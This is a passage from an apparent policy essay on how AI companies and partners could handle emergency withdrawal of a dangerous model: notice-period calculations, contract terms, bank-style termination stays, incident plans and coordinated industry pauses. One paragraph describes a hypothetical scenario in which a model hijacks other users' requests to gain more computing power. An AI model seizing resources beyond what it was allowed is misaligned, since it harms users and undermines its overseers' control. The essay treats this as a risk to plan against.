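Partners' ability to retaliate explains both the 2023 reversal, when Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and the loss of the AGI clause, when Microsoft could veto the restructuring. No cloud provider is known to have withheld computing power in any of the eight cases. Retaliation does not always work. The Pentagon seriously harmed Anthropic, but the company had many other customers and a court order that limited the damage, and it kept its two prohibitions.

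Most of the cases in the table fit the explanation that a decision stands when the people it hurts cannot withhold something the decision-maker needs. This conclusion is tentative. With eight cases and six explanations, several explanations will fit by chance. The sample also leaves out any committee that quietly gave in to a partner, because nobody would have heard of it. Two of the eight powers have never stopped anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and want laboratories to test theirs in front of independent observers. Such a test would show whether the stop mechanism works, but not how partners would react to a real loss.

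### How much notice is worth giving

An invented example shows how to weigh notice against danger. Suppose a model in service has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of causing a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage. Each extra day then has an expected cost of

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

Suppose also that a sudden withdrawal would cost partners $300 million more than one they had prepared for. Six days of notice would cost $300 million in expected harm, which cancels the saving, and any longer notice would cost more than it saves.

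The limit depends heavily on the daily chance of disaster, which is also the hardest number to estimate. The limit rises to 60 days if that chance is 0.01 per cent and falls to about 14 hours at 1 per cent.

Notice may also give opponents time to defeat the action. If they have a chance *p* of blocking the withdrawal, the longest notice worth giving is

*n* = (*S* − *pH*) / *h*

where *S* is what notice saves partners, *H* is the expected harm if opponents succeed, and *h* is the expected harm per day. Suppose that a blocked withdrawal would leave the model running for another 100 days, so that *H* is about $5 billion. A 2 per cent chance of this costs $100 million and cuts the limit from six days to four. At 6 per cent the cost is $300 million, and no notice is worth giving.

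These limits are the longest notice that could be justified. The best length is usually shorter because partners gain most from the first hours of warning. Suppose the first day saves them $150 million and each later day saves half as much as the day before. The third day then saves only $37.5 million and costs $50 million, so two days would be best. If the chance of defeat were above 2.5 per cent, it would be better to give no notice.

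The company's partners would bear the $300 million, but most of the $50 billion would fall on people with no ties to the company. A company that negotiates notice periods only with its partners is therefore likely to promise them too much notice.

### Terms that could satisfy both sides

Few companies seem to have written contracts with this problem in mind. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that terms specific to AI were rare in a search of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. Seven kinds of term could help.

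| Term | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety exception | Let the supplier stop at once, without breach, for a serious danger | The supplier could use it to escape a bad deal |
| Graded notice | Allow long notice for minor dangers and none for the worst | Somebody must judge severity quickly |
| Confidential warning | Alert a few named people at critical customers | Leaks |
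| Fallback model | Keep a substitute ready | It may have the same fault |
| Fee suspension | End charges when service ends | It does not cover lost business |
| Exit rights | Let customers leave without penalty | A cautious supplier may lose customers |
| Take-or-pay relief | Postpone payment for idle computers | The cloud provider will charge for the risk |

A safety exception should also cover promises about availability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that uptime guarantees exclude exceptional situations, so that a supplier does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. To prevent abuse, the contract could require a written finding from the safety body, which has no sales to protect, and an outside review within a fixed time.

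The notice a supplier gives can depend on the customer as well as the danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical users first, then other businesses, then individual subscribers. In one of their hypothetical incidents, emergency services keep full access while the supplier limits everyone else. In another, the supplier cuts off even its trusted customers because attackers might take over their accounts. A promise of continued access for hospitals would therefore need an exception for incidents in which their accounts might be taken over.

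Confidential warnings work best when the recipients need only enough time to switch to a fallback and have no right to object. They would have to agree not to pass on the news and, if the supplier is a public company, not to trade shares on it. But a warning is risky when the decision is to dismiss an executive, because the executive's allies could use the time to organise.

A fallback has to be safe as well as available. The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to seek, among other remedies, a return to an earlier model. But the earlier model may have the same fault if the company trained both with the method that caused it. O'Brien and colleagues also want customers to maintain their own backups, especially in critical infrastructure. A backup from another supplier would protect them better, though keeping two systems ready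 costs more.

The National Law Review also advises customers to secure a right to leave after a safety failure, with help in moving their work. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* advises customers to work out what they would need to change suppliers in 90 to 180 days, and to agree in advance on what the help will cost. They usually cannot take the model with them, but they can take their prompts, test data and logs. It also suggests "run-off support", which keeps the old service going during the move. This support would defeat a safety stop if it meant running the dangerous model for another three months, so the contract should let the supplier provide it with a different model.

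Relief from take-or-pay commitments would protect the safety body from pressure by its own company's finance department. But if payments stop entirely during a safety pause, an AI company with more computers than it needs has a reason to fake one. Postponing the payments instead removes most of that incentive. Under Anthropic's reported agreement with xAI, a clause allowing 14 days of relief a year would postpone about $575 million. The provider would still receive the money later and could rent out the idle machines in the meantime.

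### The ban on leaving a failing bank

None of those terms would have kept the 2023 dismissal in place, because Microsoft's influence came from what it could offer OpenAI's staff. A more relevant rule comes from bank resolution, the law on how authorities take over failing banks. It briefly stops a bank's trading partners from ending their contracts just because the authorities have seized the bank.

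Large banks hold enormous numbers of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. These contracts commonly let one side terminate if the other becomes insolvent. This protects each partner, but Financial Regulation International's *The ISDA 2015 Universal Resolution Stay Protocol* explains that the results can be disastrous, because the failing firm loses contracts it needs to manage risk and obtain cash. If every partner terminates at once, the bank may stop functioning before it can be rescued.

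American law already provided for a short stay on the termination of derivatives contracts when regulators seized an ordinary insured bank. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, instead went into ordinary bankruptcy in September 2008, where holders of derivatives were exempt from the usual freeze on creditors. Most of them terminated their contracts within weeks. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators and central banks, called Lehman's disorderly collapse "a sharp and painful lesson" and discussed temporary stays in its 2011 reform proposals. Its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*, the international standard, has an annex on them.

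A typical stay works like this:

1. The authorities seize the bank. The seizure alone does not entitle its partners to terminate.
2. For one or two business days, the partners must keep their contracts in place as long as the bank keeps making the payments it owes.
3. The authorities use that time to decide whether to move the contracts to a sound institution.
4. Partners whose contracts move must continue with the new institution. Those left behind regain the right to terminate.

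A national law may not bind a contract governed by foreign law (Markets Media, *ISDA Launches Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol*), so regulators asked the largest dealers to accept stays by contract. According to ISDA, the trade association that writes the standard derivatives agreements, all 18 had done so by November 2014, as a stopgap until countries passed comprehensive laws. A year later, 21 major banks signed a broader version at its launch (ISDA (2015)).

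Investment funds were more wary, since a stay can trap them in contracts with a failing bank. The Managed Funds Association's *Too Big to Default* (2015) supported the orderly liquidation of failing institutions but stressed that many of its members' investors had lost heavily when Lehman collapsed.

An AI company could similarly ask its investors, lenders and cloud providers to promise that, for ten days after an emergency decision by the safety body, they would not terminate their contracts, demand early repayment or fund a departing team. That would have covered all five days of the OpenAI crisis and given the directors time to explain themselves. Employees could still have resigned, but they would have had to find another backer. The promise would need careful drafting, because agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff can break competition law.

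A stay works much less well for customers. A seized bank keeps paying its partners during the stay, but the customers of a withdrawn model get nothing, and it would be unfair to stop them from going elsewhere. The history of bank stays also suggests that an AI company acting alone could not easily obtain a promise to honor a stay, since the banks signed after their regulators had asked them to.

### Plans for withdrawing a model

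O'Brien and colleagues offer a detailed plan for dealing with a model that proves dangerous after release. They want developers to have several responses ready, so that shutdown is not the only choice. A company could block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses or withdraw the model entirely. A narrower response disrupts partners less, so it is easier to order early.

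They also want the company to decide in advance who can give the order. In one of their scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. When more than 3 per cent of its answers are unsatisfactory, an automatic rule shuts out all but essential users. The head of the security team then orders a full shutdown before dawn, without waking the chief executive. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, would have to work through the board.

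The plan has weaknesses, most of which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. False alarms would hurt customers needlessly, and in some industries a sudden shutdown could kill people. A company that acted responsibly might lose customers to a less careful rival. Developers might test less before release if they expected to correct mistakes later. And nobody can recall a model whose files are already public. To reduce the financial penalty for acting, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a mutual insurance fund, like those shipowners use, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict rules, or careful developers would end up paying for the mistakes of careless ones.

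Others would give the decision to an outsider. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares advanced models to aircraft and argues for blocking or reversing the release of those that fail safety tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract that lets a supervisor stop large training runs, releases of very capable models and the use of AI agents outside a secure environment. The supervisor would be paid from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute. An emergency stop would be short unless a separate independent body extended it, and the laboratory could appeal quickly. Partners would then know the date by which someone had to justify the stop or end it.

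Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for reviewing decisions, admit that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They therefore see the contract as preparation for a law. Anthropic's more modest plan, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is to have outside evaluators work inside the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents. That should help a safety body learn the facts, but it does not let the evaluators stop anything.

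### Pausing together

A partner's threat to move to a rival has less force if the rivals have paused too. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models while the first developer investigates. Everyone resumes only after meeting set safety thresholds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the scheme under American competition law.

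The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause:

- If each developer decides alone, under public pressure, there is little risk, because competition law mainly forbids agreements.
- If they sign a contract with one another, a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output without considering its benefits.
- If each signs separately with the same auditor, the risk remains, but independent and objective tests would give them a better defence.
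- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not break competition law.

The simplest binding arrangement companies could make among themselves is also the most exposed to a lawsuit. Felstead wants Congress or regulators to allow genuine safety agreements. Critics of government intervention fear it would mostly protect the largest AI companies from competition.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two rivals would slow down without any government. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If they start level with safety research, both do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing when

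λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

where λ is the effective risk of disaster from racing, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Suppose that racing together would raise profits by 10 per cent a year and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The threshold is then a 5 per cent risk of disaster each year.

Past that threshold is a middle range of risk where either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Racing stops being stable only when the risk is high. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they would accept more danger than the public should. Restraint becomes harder if a firm can hide its progress until release, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Outside evaluators would therefore make a joint pause easier to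 sustain, even if they had no power to order one.

A long pause also becomes harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposed pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. Because computing power would keep growing during the pause, a country that cheated in the last year could catch up with the frozen frontier much faster than one that cheated in the first, so inspectors would have less and less time to notice.

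The companies have begun to discuss common limits. At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Each laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing the next limit. The education technology writer Stephen Downes called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). His objection has some force, because the limits would rise and the proposal does not specify who would judge the safeguards.

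OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. A laboratory could stay below a limit based on this measure and still build a far more capable system. A better measure would let partners see a pause coming months ahead, but it would not help them prepare for a fault discovered without warning in a model well below the limit.
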